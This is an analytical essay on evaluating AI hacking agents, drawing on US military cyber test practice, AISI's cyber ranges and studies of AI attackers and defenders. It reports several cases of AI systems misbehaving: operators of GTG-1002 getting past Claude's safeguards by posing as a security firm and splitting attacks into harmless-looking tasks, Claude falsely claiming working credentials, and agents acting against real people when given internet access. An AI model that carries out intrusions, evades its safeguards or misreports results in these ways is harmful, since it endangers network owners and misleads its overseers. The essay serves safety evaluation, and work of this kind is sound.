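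Midway starts fill this gap, as white cards do. Suppose an attack has four parts: finding a weak machine, breaking into it, stealing an administrator's credentials and using them to take over the network. The evaluator starts some runs at the beginning of each part, with the earlier parts already complete, and finds success rates of 90%, 80%, 10% and 90%. If the parts are independent, the agent will complete the whole attack in about 6.5% of runs (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9). In ten full runs, an evaluator would have about an even chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the agent was harmless.

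The midway starts are more useful because they show that the agent is good at everything except stealing credentials. If an attacker could buy the credentials, the agent would complete the other three parts about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A safety team should care about that figure because stolen passwords are for sale. The Navy's severity rating similarly takes into account what the attacker needed and how easily a real enemy could get it.

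The same method can help with a problem in AISI's results. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the ranges cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a plan going through a long attack. An evaluator can multiply the success rates for the separate parts of an attack and compare the product with the success rate for complete runs. If an agent completes each of four parts 90% of the time, it should complete the whole attack in about 66% of runs. If it succeeds in only 2 of 10 runs, chance alone would produce a result that poor less than 0.5% of the time. The likely explanation is something that only matters in long runs, such as losing track of earlier discoveries.

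Modest completion rates on long attacks don't need such an explanation, though, because a small chance of failure at each step is enough to produce them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrower cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones only about 30% of the time and Mythos Preview about 60%. In an attack with 32 independent steps, success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step would produce those results.

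Midway starts have their own weakness because the evaluator has to invent the state the agent inherits. An agent that reaches the third part by itself has used up some of its budget and may have left traces in the logs, but it may also have collected passwords that help later. A tidy artificial start leaves out all of these effects. The evaluator can reduce the problem by saving the state of a real run that got that far and restarting from there.

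### Help that nobody meant to give

A mistake in the router's configuration let Zero Energy's agents fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, according to Help Net Security. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had meant them to start as outsiders, but they effectively started closer to nearsiders.

This differed from a white card in that the agents had to find the mistake and work out how to exploit it, which takes skill. Real routers also have configuration mistakes. But the planned test included the outward-facing machines, and the agents could skip them. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from a favorable position, but weaker evidence that they can get past its outer defenses.

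An earlier attack can also make a later one easier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, reports that one AI model saved time and money by using progress a different model had made on the same target. RAND treats this as a real danger because an owner who only partly cleans up after an intrusion may leave an easier path for the next attacker. In an evaluation, leftover progress also gives the second model credit for the first one's work. Evaluators need to restore the target before every run, or deliberately leave the old access in place and record it as a midway start.

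### Adding defenders

RAND, like AISI, wants future tests to include active defenders, which could lower scores sharply. Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones 60% of the time. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attack down, the agent would escape detection about 52% of the time, and its completion rate would fall to about 31%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would escape only 3.4% of the time and complete the attack about 2% of the time. Real steps vary in how easy they are to detect, and an agent could learn to be stealthier, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that a score from a test without defenders is compatible with almost any level of danger to a defended network.

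Defenders are also hard to supply. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Ten runs in each of the four conditions above would cost about $17,000 in model use, which is cheap for a government institute, but the twenty runs with defenders would require about 850 hours of defense. Human defenders would also tire and learn the agent's habits, so the twentieth run would not be a repeat of the first. A Defense Department red team avoids much of this problem because it doesn't need to repeat its attack dozens of times to produce a useful finding.

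Tests with AI defenders would be easier to repeat than tests with human ones. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, claims in its press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) that active AI defense cut attackers' success from 100% to 0%. The company has an interest in that result, and the drop could come from a strong defense or from an attacker that made no effort to hide. Evaluators would need to test an AI defender against attackers of known skill before using it to grade a new attacker.

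As a cheaper intermediate step, evaluators can run detection software in the background without letting anyone act on its alerts. Security staff then review each run and mark the point at which they would have cut the agent off. This is better than ignoring alerts, and much better than having staff approve flagged actions, as the ARTEMIS study did. But staff reviewing a record at leisure may notice things they would have missed on a live night shift. The agent also never has to recover from losing its access, though a capable one might have kept a second way in.

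### Repairs and reused findings

In the Defense Department's sequence, the program office repairs the target between the assessments. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator is to repair the agent. If the agent fails in the assisted test because its command line cuts off long outputs, the evaluator can fix the tool before the contested test. This strengthens the attacker rather than the target, but like the Department's repairs, it removes an avoidable weakness before the more demanding test.

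AISI has also run an exercise where the Department's sequence fits without changes, because the system under test was its own cloud infrastructure. AISI used AI agents to look for misconfigurations and found some. The approaches that took more human effort, including one where people steered the agents, gave more conclusive results. AISI's monitoring also flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI says the exercise made its research systems more resilient.

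Passing the assisted test's findings to the agent would inflate its contested score, just as the vulnerability descriptions raised GPT-4's score in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. Even if the evaluator doesn't pass them on, an agent that keeps a memory between runs may retain details of the network, and engineers who remember it may write instructions or tools that happen to suit that target. A safer design uses two networks of similar difficulty, with the assisted test on one and the contested test on the other, and then swaps them for a second set of runs with a fresh agent and different engineers.

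The Department's reason for sharing findings also applies less strongly to agents. Red teams need the help because their time is scarce, but an agent run costs only a few hundred dollars, so the agent can do its own reconnaissance. Sharing still makes sense when the test represents an attacker who can learn things that outside scanning cannot reveal, for example by recruiting an employee or stealing the network plans. In that case, the evaluator should give the agent the plans and report the result separately from runs where the agent did its own reconnaissance.

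## What is the difference between developmental and operational testing for an AI agent?

The cooperative and adversarial assessments are both operational tests. Engineers have usually tested a system for years before these assessments, and AI developers likewise test their models long before public release. Evaluators can use the same hacking task in an early test and a late one to answer different questions.

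### Two purposes and two sets of testers

Developmental testing looks for technical faults that engineers can fix. The Department of War also wants the results to help it choose between designs and decide whether to accept a contractor's product.

An operational test informs decisions about using a system. Title 10 of the US Code defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A system can pass every engineering test but fail an operational test because its crew can't operate it under pressure.

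Officials outside the operational test director's office approve developmental tests. A chief developmental tester or equivalent official chooses the developmental team and approves the government's test plans. For the largest programs, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering approves the overall developmental plan.

Operational testers need a production-like system, but developmental testers may work on a single component, a prototype or a digital copy. The Department of War asks developmental testers to use representative operators where feasible and lets them use stand-ins for the real defenders.

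A developmental tester working on Standard's dispatch system might put a vehicle gateway on a workbench, send it false messages and find that it accepts them. The engineers add a check, and the tester confirms that the gateway now rejects the messages. In the operational test, real dispatchers work a shift while a red team attacks. The testers might find that the new check delays genuine messages so much that the dispatchers have switched it off.

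### From six phases to overlapping tests

*DoD Joint Cyber T&E Policy and Guidance* (Standard and Thomas, 2023) shows how the Department's old six testing phases would fit into a continuous process. Testing would start with subcomponents and extend to whole systems as the design matured, and each program would set its own schedule.

Standard and Thomas listed several ways to combine tests. Contractors and the government can test together during engineering, and testers can add cyberattacks to ordinary laboratory performance tests. After delivery, developmental and operational testers can hold a joint event to examine the effects on the mission. They share the data but evaluate it separately, and the Department of War requires separate objectives for each kind of test. In a joint test of the dispatch system, engineers might study why the gateway accepted a message while operational testers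 measure how long the dispatchers lost sight of their vehicles.

The Department of War requires a program to undergo an operational test even after many joint events. Federal law also bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test. Engineers may still be changing the system during a joint event, so a good result may apply to a version that nobody will use.

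The change has reached the services unevenly. OPTEVFOR still described its work in terms of the six phases in October 2025, three months after Standard announced their end. The developmental guidebook has reached version 3.1, according to the change record in the Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026). In a cyber table top, engineers, operators and people playing the attackers talk through possible attacks on a system. OPTEVFOR encourages these exercises, particularly when a system is too incomplete to test, but does not let them replace a test.

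### From a training checkpoint to a released agent

A laboratory that runs hacking challenges on a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, is doing something close to developmental testing. The results go to the people building the model, who can change the training, add refusals or repair the agent's tools. The product's classifiers and account controls may not exist yet, and the only users are researchers.

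An operational test of an intrusion agent would use the released model with its actual safeguards and the tools available to customers. Its operators would have the skills and aims of people likely to misuse it. Richard and colleagues distinguish between the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which includes the operators and their organization. They argue that some behavior appears only in the deployed system. Scores on AISI's ranges measure agents, so they leave out what a human attacker would add or get wrong.

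In an operational test of a military system, testers report whether it helps its users carry out their mission. When the system is an intrusion agent, the user's mission is a crime, and the agent, unlike most weapons, has safeguards meant to stop its own user. The evaluator therefore has to measure the agent's skill at intrusion together with the user's skill at getting around those safeguards.

The developer's monitoring staff act as defenders in such a test, so an evaluator can time them as the Navy times a ship's crew. If the testers need two days for each intrusion and the developer closes their accounts after ten days, they can complete about five intrusions. A safeguard that never blocks a request could still limit the damage this way, provided the attacker cannot quickly open new accounts.

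### Who is the typical user?

A developer can't use real attackers in a test, but it can study their past attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes one case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them.

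Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. They got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security firm and splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings.

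GTG-1002 involved real users, a released product and its actual safeguards, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce. But it had no comparison group. Anthropic was the only source for most of the details, and its report did not include the technical indicators that outside investigators would need to check the account. The small number of successful break-ins could mean that the agent was weak or that most of the targets were well defended.

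For a skilled team, the main benefit may be speed. If a team spends 100 hours on each target and an agent does 80% of the work, the team needs only 20 hours and can attack five times as many targets. If the agent does 90%, the team can attack ten times as many. Checking the agent's false claims reduces the gain. If the agent does 80% of the work but checking adds ten hours per target, the team can attack only about 3.3 times as many.

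Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic's percentage is a share of the work the group actually did. An agent may run thousands of scans that a human team would never have attempted, so its share of the activity can be larger than the share of labor it saves. Estimating the labor saved would require a comparison with a similar team attacking similar targets without the agent.

An evaluation that reports only the success rate per target would not show the gain in speed. If a team breaks into 10% of its targets with or without the agent, but the agent lets it attack fifty targets instead of ten, it gets into five instead of one. For state teams, evaluators should therefore also report the hours of human labor needed for each successful intrusion.

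Novices raise a different question, because an agent may let them do things they couldn't do without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a controlled study of 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The volunteers did not complete significantly more phases of the attacks with the model.

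A study of this size could easily miss a real benefit. If 31 novices working alone each had a 20% chance of success, and another 31 working with a model each had a 40% chance, a standard statistical test would fail to detect the difference in more than half of such studies. Testing the same people twice, as Meta did, usually makes a study more sensitive. But the volunteers always had the model in the second stage, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

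Meta's result also concerns a 2024 assistant that people had to consult at each step. An agent that can complete a 32-step attack by itself, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, leaves a novice with much less to do. RAND's title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reflects that change.

A new study should compare people working alone, people working with the agent, and the agent working alone. If the agent succeeds in 40% of its runs alone but novices using it succeed in only 25%, the novices are probably giving it poor instructions or stopping it too early, and the agent's score would overstate the danger from them. If skilled criminals using the agent succeed 70% of the time, its score understates the danger they pose.

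Safeguards widen the gap between novices and skilled teams. Suppose the agent completes an attack in 60% of runs with its safeguards off. A novice who gets around the safeguards in 5% of attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, while a team that gets around them in 80% would succeed about 48% of the time. This assumes that the agent works equally well after someone has evaded its safeguards, so both estimates may be too high. Dividing an attack into innocent-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did, can hide the overall goal from the agent and make planning harder.

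No single user is typical, so evaluators should report results separately for each group they test. If they can test only one group, skilled criminals are probably the best choice for a decision about general release. They can rephrase a request until a safeguard fails, and unlike a state team, they may not have the staff to run many intrusions without an agent.

### Which version does a score describe?

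A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so AI evaluators need to be as precise about versions as the Navy's testers are. In 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. A score for the underlying model measures a skill that both products share, but their customers may not be able to use it equally.

Suppose two products use the same model, which scores 60% with its safeguards off. If one product's safeguards stop 90% of the attacks and the other's stop 20%, users would succeed about 6% of the time with the first and 48% with the second. A report that gave only the 60% would be accurate about the model but overstate the danger of either product, while one that gave only the 6% would omit what could happen if someone defeated the stricter safeguards.

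| Configuration tested | Whom the score describes |
|---|---|
| Training checkpoint, safeguards off | Nobody outside the developer, though it gives early warning of what the finished model may do |
| Finished model, safeguards off | An attacker who has stolen the model or can get around all its safeguards |
| Released product, safeguards on | A customer as good as the testers at getting around those safeguards |
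| Downloadable model, refusals trained away | Anyone able to download and retrain it |

An agent's configuration also includes its instructions, tools, memory and time limit. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may select tools or add other agents as helpers after certification, so the deployed configuration may differ from the one testers examined. An evaluator can record which tools the agent had at the start and which it used in each run.

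### When should evaluators test again?

The Navy's questions about corrected deficiencies, new attack paths and new threats help planners decide whether an earlier result still holds. OPTEVFOR also has a process for deciding how much new testing a changed system needs. Planners consider new capabilities, changes to hardware or software, and changes in who can reach the system. They can then require no operational test, send operational testers to observe a developmental test, or require a formal operational test.

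OPTEVFOR's examples are an anti-aircraft missile that gains a role against surface targets, a computer that moves from Windows 10 to Windows 11, and a policy that gives more maintenance staff access to a system. For an AI agent, the respective equivalents could be a new tool for analyzing compiled software, a model update, and a wider release.

After a model update, evaluators should first repeat the steps that the previous version failed. In the earlier example of a four-part attack, the agent completed only about 6.5% of full runs because it rarely stole credentials. If an update raises its success at that step from 10% to 60%, the agent will complete the whole attack about 39% of the time. Evaluators could detect this danger by repeating only the credential step, which would take much less work than repeating the whole attack.

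For systems that change often, OPTEVFOR suggests fully testing the first version in service, then matching later tests to the scope of each change. AI developers could adopt this approach, but small updates can add up. On the earlier skill scale, an agent two points below a target's difficulty succeeds about 12% of the time. An update that adds 0.2 points raises the rate to about 14%, a change too small to detect in ten runs. After ten such updates, the agent succeeds half the time. Evaluators should compare each version with the one that received the full test, and repeat the full test at regular intervals even if no single update seems important.

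Some new tools need little or no testing. OPTEVFOR considers leaving an application out of testing if testers have already examined its host environment and it opens no new routes for an attacker. An evaluator could similarly skip testing a calendar tool that gives an agent no new way to reach or attack a computer. A tool that scans networks would need testing, even if the model had not changed.

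Longer run budgets are easy to overlook because they change neither the model nor its tools. The Navy's question about new threats covers them best, since an attacker with more money is more dangerous. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of ten-hour runs. If its chance of success stays the same in each further ten hours, it will succeed in about 59% of forty-hour runs (1 − 0.8^4). Real agents may get stuck and improve less, or they may need a long time to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have made at least half of its successful runs fail.

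Evaluators can avoid some retests by recording when each success occurred. If nearly all the successes come early and the agent then repeats itself without making progress, extra time probably won't help much. If it is still making progress when the time runs out, the score applies only to that time limit.

A Navy program office that has repaired faults can ask for a *verification of correction of deficiencies*, in which testers check only the faults that the program manager reports as fixed or substantially mitigated. OPTEVFOR says that this check cannot change a system's verdict from "Not Cyber Survivable" to "Cyber Survivable". It can sometimes reverse an unfavorable result from other kinds of testing, in programs that DOT&E does not oversee.

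The rule makes sense because developers repair only the faults that testers found. Suppose two teams independently look for ways around an AI model's safeguards. One finds four and the other finds five, with two in common. A method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total as 4 × 5 / 2, or ten. The teams have found seven different ways, so about three remain unknown. The true number may be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest ones. If the developer blocks all seven, the model will pass a check of the fixes even though an attacker can still get through.

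An evaluator who has judged a product's safeguards inadequate should keep that judgment until testers have attacked the updated product using methods of their own choice. The Department of War also requires developmental testers to make sure that fixes do not introduce exploitable weaknesses. A model update can introduce them by changing how the model responds to requests the fix was not meant to address.

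Developers may also respond to a bad result by removing a tool or shortening the agent's runs. Confirming that the restriction works proves little about the danger, because an attacker may be able to supply the same tool or carry the agent's notes into a new session. The evaluator has to let the testers try both workarounds before accepting that the restriction has made the product safer.

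## When can a cyber range stand in for a real network?

A score applies to the version of the agent that was tested and the network it was tested on. AISI's ranges imitate company networks, and the Navy sometimes tests a laboratory copy because it can't safely attack the ship. Both have to decide how far their results apply to the real systems, and the Defense Department has a formal procedure for this.

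The Department wants red teams to attack a system in its normal surroundings. DOT&E (2018) accepted that some tests might need a cyber range, an isolated network built for attack and defense, to demonstrate the effects on a mission. It told the operational test agencies to ensure that these ranges were accredited, meaning officially judged close enough to the real system for a stated use. Under the current rules, a range may replace the operational system only in limited circumstances, and only if it is accredited and the operational test director approves beforehand.

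OPTEVFOR lets testers use a range only after they have exhausted every option for a live test. Acceptable reasons include danger to human life, damage that would stop a ship from meeting its commitments, and the lack of an available ship.

### What the Navy requires of a model network

A range can supplement a live test. The red team might rehearse an attack on a laboratory copy to make sure it won't harm the real system, or search the copy for weaknesses to exploit later on the ship. If the range replaces the live test, its errors may go uncorrected, and OPTEVFOR warns that this puts the adequacy of the test at significant risk.

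The handbook describes two kinds of error. A false positive is a vulnerability that exists only in the model. Suppose the laboratory copy of Standard's vehicle gateway still has its factory password, which technicians have changed in every real vehicle. Engineers would waste time on the finding, and later testers would start with wrong information. A false negative is a real vulnerability missing from the model, such as a maintenance port left out of the copy. Without a later live test, nobody would record it.

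To judge how likely these errors are, OPTEVFOR requires the program office to supply a table of differences. Each hardware, software and interface component has a row, and the columns describe how the model departs from the system in service. The comparison covers:

- software and hardware versions
- the connections between components and the layout of the network
- links to outside systems, and the data that crosses them
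- data flows inside the system
- protection features, and whether they are switched on

The program office must also list the components that are missing or simulated, explain how each one affects the system's behavior, and say whether it recommends the model. The office has an interest in a favorable test, so it matters that OPTEVFOR makes the accreditation decision. OPTEVFOR can accredit the model fully, accredit it with limitations, or refuse. Testers examine the model during planning, but OPTEVFOR makes the formal decision after testing and before it signs the final report.

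Every test plan that relies on a model must also include a limitation titled "Use of cyber M&S" (modeling and simulation) and rate its severity. The limitation may be "minor" if the model is nearly identical to the real system and a live test will follow. It should be at least "major" if no live test will follow and the model differs so much from the real system that testers can do little more than look for vulnerabilities.

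Even a perfect technical copy would not reproduce how the crew normally behaves. OPTEVFOR needs to know how well operators and technicians keep a mission going under attack and recover what they lose, but it doubts that people respond authentically in a laboratory. A dispatcher who knows no patient is waiting may calmly follow the recovery checklist, or may not bother with it. OPTEVFOR therefore says it may be unable to judge survivability from a model alone.

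### How AISI built The Last Ones

AISI began with public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore set out to build its own ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, met only part of this aim because it had no defensive tools.

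The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must scout the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how compiled software operates. The task has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. In the original evaluation, the agent ran in a simple loop and used Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, plus some extra cyber tools. Software condensed the agent's record of its work so it could continue through a long run. The largest budgets were 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

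AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours of work to complete the attack, but the network has no defenders. An expert who had to avoid detection would probably need longer.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of the attack in April 2026, with Mythos Preview succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later joined AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

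| Model on The Last Ones | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | — |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | — |
| GLM-5.2 | July | — | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

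Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to prove that Mythos Preview improved between April and May. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best systems' abilities can change with later versions of the same model.

The first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is an example of a false negative. The checkpoint got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. Most of a range's score can depend on a different kind of target from the one it is named after.

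Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once. The same assessment included 41 tasks that required the model to exploit flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code in these tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average. A model can evidently complete The Last Ones without being able to write exploits at that level, so an evaluator who used only this range could overlook a large difference in skill.

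AISI's token budget also limits the scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many attackers could afford to spend much more.

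The Last Ones has no defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI noted that it contains an intentional attack path. AISI limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks that the attacker can already access. That limit is close to what the Navy calls an intended use, although AISI stated it after the test.

AISI also predicted that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones.

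### What Zero Energy corrected

AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, tools that detect attacks on individual computers, and real-time incident response. It has since built a series of harder ranges, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), but even the hardest, Zero Energy, had nobody to respond to an attack.

Help Net Security lists several other differences from a real network. AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from intruders, because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Switching it off probably helped the agents, since stealing credentials is a standard way to move through a Windows network. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so the range would be more vulnerable than a promptly updated network but less vulnerable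 than one a year behind on updates.

Zero Energy also had no real users, no cloud service to manage identities and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The router mistake that let agents fake internal connections was what the Navy calls a false positive, a vulnerability that came from the range and not from any network it represented. A table of differences written before the test would have missed it because AISI had not intended it. This is a good reason to make the final accreditation decision after the runs, as OPTEVFOR does.

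AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the agents' performance. But the results are a floor only for the agents' skill on this kind of network. Even if AISI has underestimated an agent's skill, the agent could succeed less often against a company with an alert security team than it did on the range.

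AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, while Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter time may be from the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost still distinguish these two models on Zero Energy, though completion rates no longer do.

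### What happens when AI agents defend the network

AI agents are the cheapest way to add defenders to a cyber range that lacks them. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own while attacking the other's. The defender had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacker knew only its opponent's network address.

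The attackers gained access in 13 of 46 attempts, or 28.3%. The defenders patched at least one vulnerability in 25 of 46, or 54.3%. The difference was statistically significant, but it depended on counting any patch as a successful defense. When the defenders also had to keep the machine's services available, their rate fell to 23.9%. When they also had to prevent every intrusion, it fell to 15.2%. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

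The result is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because a study of this size would miss a difference between true rates of 28% and 15% more than half the time. The researchers nevertheless presented it as a challenge to claims that AI favors attackers. They treated the attack and defense results as independent and argued that this made a significant difference harder to find. That is true if an obvious flaw helps both sides in the same match. But a good patch also keeps the attacker out, which could make the calculation understate the uncertainty.

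A weak attacker could also make a defender look good. The strictest definition gave the defender credit when the attacker failed to find or exploit a flaw. Twelve matches were draws, and the most common result was that neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running. Every match included defenders, so the experiment couldn't measure how much they reduced the attackers' success.

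*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Alias Robotics, makes that comparison by running an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a business scenario, the defender slowed the attacker threefold and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

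These results support the suspicion that scores from undefended ranges are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a defended network, but they also reflect an unusually powerful defender. In one arrangement, a single agent had administrator access to every machine and could change them all at once. The defenders also strengthened the machines within minutes of the start, so they probably stopped some attacks by removing weaknesses before the attacker arrived. A company's security team would have to check whether each change might stop somebody from working. In the 2025 matches, fewer than half of the teams that patched a vulnerability also kept full availability. The 2026 study scored attackers by the flags or machines they captured, which does not penalize a defender for breaking a useful service.

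An evaluator needs to record containment and recovery as well as detection, as the Navy does. In the business scenario, a smaller defensive model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it then failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which provided the military and business scenarios. Like Alias Robotics, the company benefits if customers conclude that ranges need AI defenders. Independent testers should repeat the comparison with a defender that has the same powers as a real security team.

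Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with AI defenders will stay challenging because the same advances help attackers and defenders. This is useful for training but makes measurement harder. Suppose the attacker's skill and the defended network's difficulty both rise from 1 to 3 on the earlier scale. The attacker's success rate on the range stays at 50%, but its success rate against a company whose defenses remain at 1 rises from 50% to 88%. Evaluators should therefore keep one defender unchanged as a reference, even if they add newer ones.

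AI defenders also don't settle OPTEVFOR's doubt about authentic human behavior. They never get tired or hesitate to wake a manager at night, and they may fall for tricks that a person would notice. An evaluator who wants to predict how an intrusion agent would perform against a human team still has to test it against one.

### A table of differences for an AI range

The Navy compares its model with a particular system, but an AI range has no single counterpart, so an evaluator who wants to draw up the same table first has to choose a reference network. The one used below belongs to a company with several hundred employees, a cloud sign-in service, and security staff who watch for alerts around the clock.

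| What differs | On AISI's range | On the reference network | Probable effect on the estimate of the agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The Last Ones: deliberate vulnerabilities | Mostly up to date, with some neglected machines | Overstates |
| Security updates | Zero Energy: none from September 2026 onward | Depends on the owner | Uncertain |
| Hardware-based protection | Zero Energy: Credential Guard off | On | Overstates |
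| Network layout | The Last Ones: about 20 machines and a planted route | Hundreds of machines and no planted route | Overstates |
| Outer defenses | Zero Energy: router accepts faked inside connections | Attacker must get past the outward-facing machines | Overstates |
| Outside services | Zero Energy: no cloud sign-in | Cloud sign-in and managed services | Uncertain |
| Users | Zero Energy: none | Employees who reuse passwords and open attachments | Understates |
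| Old equipment | Zero Energy: none | Forgotten servers and unsupported software | Understates |
| Security staff | Both: nobody responds | Staff investigate and disconnect machines | Overstates |
| Attacker's resources | Both: no human help | Attacker can add people, money and better tools | Understates |

The lack of security staff is probably the most important difference. It also makes several other rows matter more, because on a staffed network, an agent that needs many attempts to get past Credential Guard gives staff more chances to notice it.

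Missing users could make a range harder or easier to attack than a real network. Employees give an attacker passwords to steal and people to deceive, but they can also raise the alarm, like the dispatcher who noticed that the vehicles on the map had stopped. They probably help the attacker more than the defender, since most employees are not looking for intruders.

The table could also include a row for internet access. Agents that cannot look up a new vulnerability or download a tool may appear weaker than they would be if a criminal used them. AISI gave agents internet access in some tests because attackers have it. It tightened the controls after agents used that access to act against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

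An evaluator can't count the rows in the table and assume the effects cancel out. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on a range, its skill is about 0.4 points above the range's difficulty on the earlier scale. If security staff would make the real network 2 points harder and a human partner would make the attacker 1 point stronger, the real success rate would be about 36%. If the staff added 3 points of difficulty and the partner added half a point of skill, it would be about 11%. If the staff added 1 point and the partner added 2, it would be about 80%. All three sets of guesses agree with the directions in the table, so evaluators have to measure the largest effects, for example by running the same agent with and without defenders.

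The table still helps interpret individual results. A result is most convincing when an agent succeeds on a range harder than the real network or fails on an easier one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though protections were disabled and there were no security staff, so it would probably struggle against the same network with those defenses in place. It might still do better against a company with forgotten servers and careless employees.

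Accreditation would also depend on the question being tested. The Last Ones seems acceptable, with limitations, for testing whether an agent that already has access can take over a small, weakly defended network, but it is not acceptable for predicting success against the reference network. Zero Energy is better for testing whether an agent can find its own route through a hardened Windows network, though the router mistake and the disabled Credential Guard would justify a major limitation. Zero Energy has no security staff, so it could not be accredited for testing whether agents can evade them.

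### Checking a range against a live network

The Navy can downgrade a limitation to minor partly because a live test will follow. An AI evaluator could likewise run an agent on a range and then on a similar live network whose owner has agreed to the test. If the agent does much better or worse on the live network, the evaluator learns that the table left something out or underrated its importance. The ARTEMIS study shows that live tests are possible, but they need strict limits on the agent's actions, which rule out some of the most damaging attacks.

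The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a check that takes fewer resources. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown vulnerabilities, because models with high benchmark scores may not be good at finding and fixing real ones. This tests an agent's ability to find flaws in code, but not its ability to move through a network or avoid detection.

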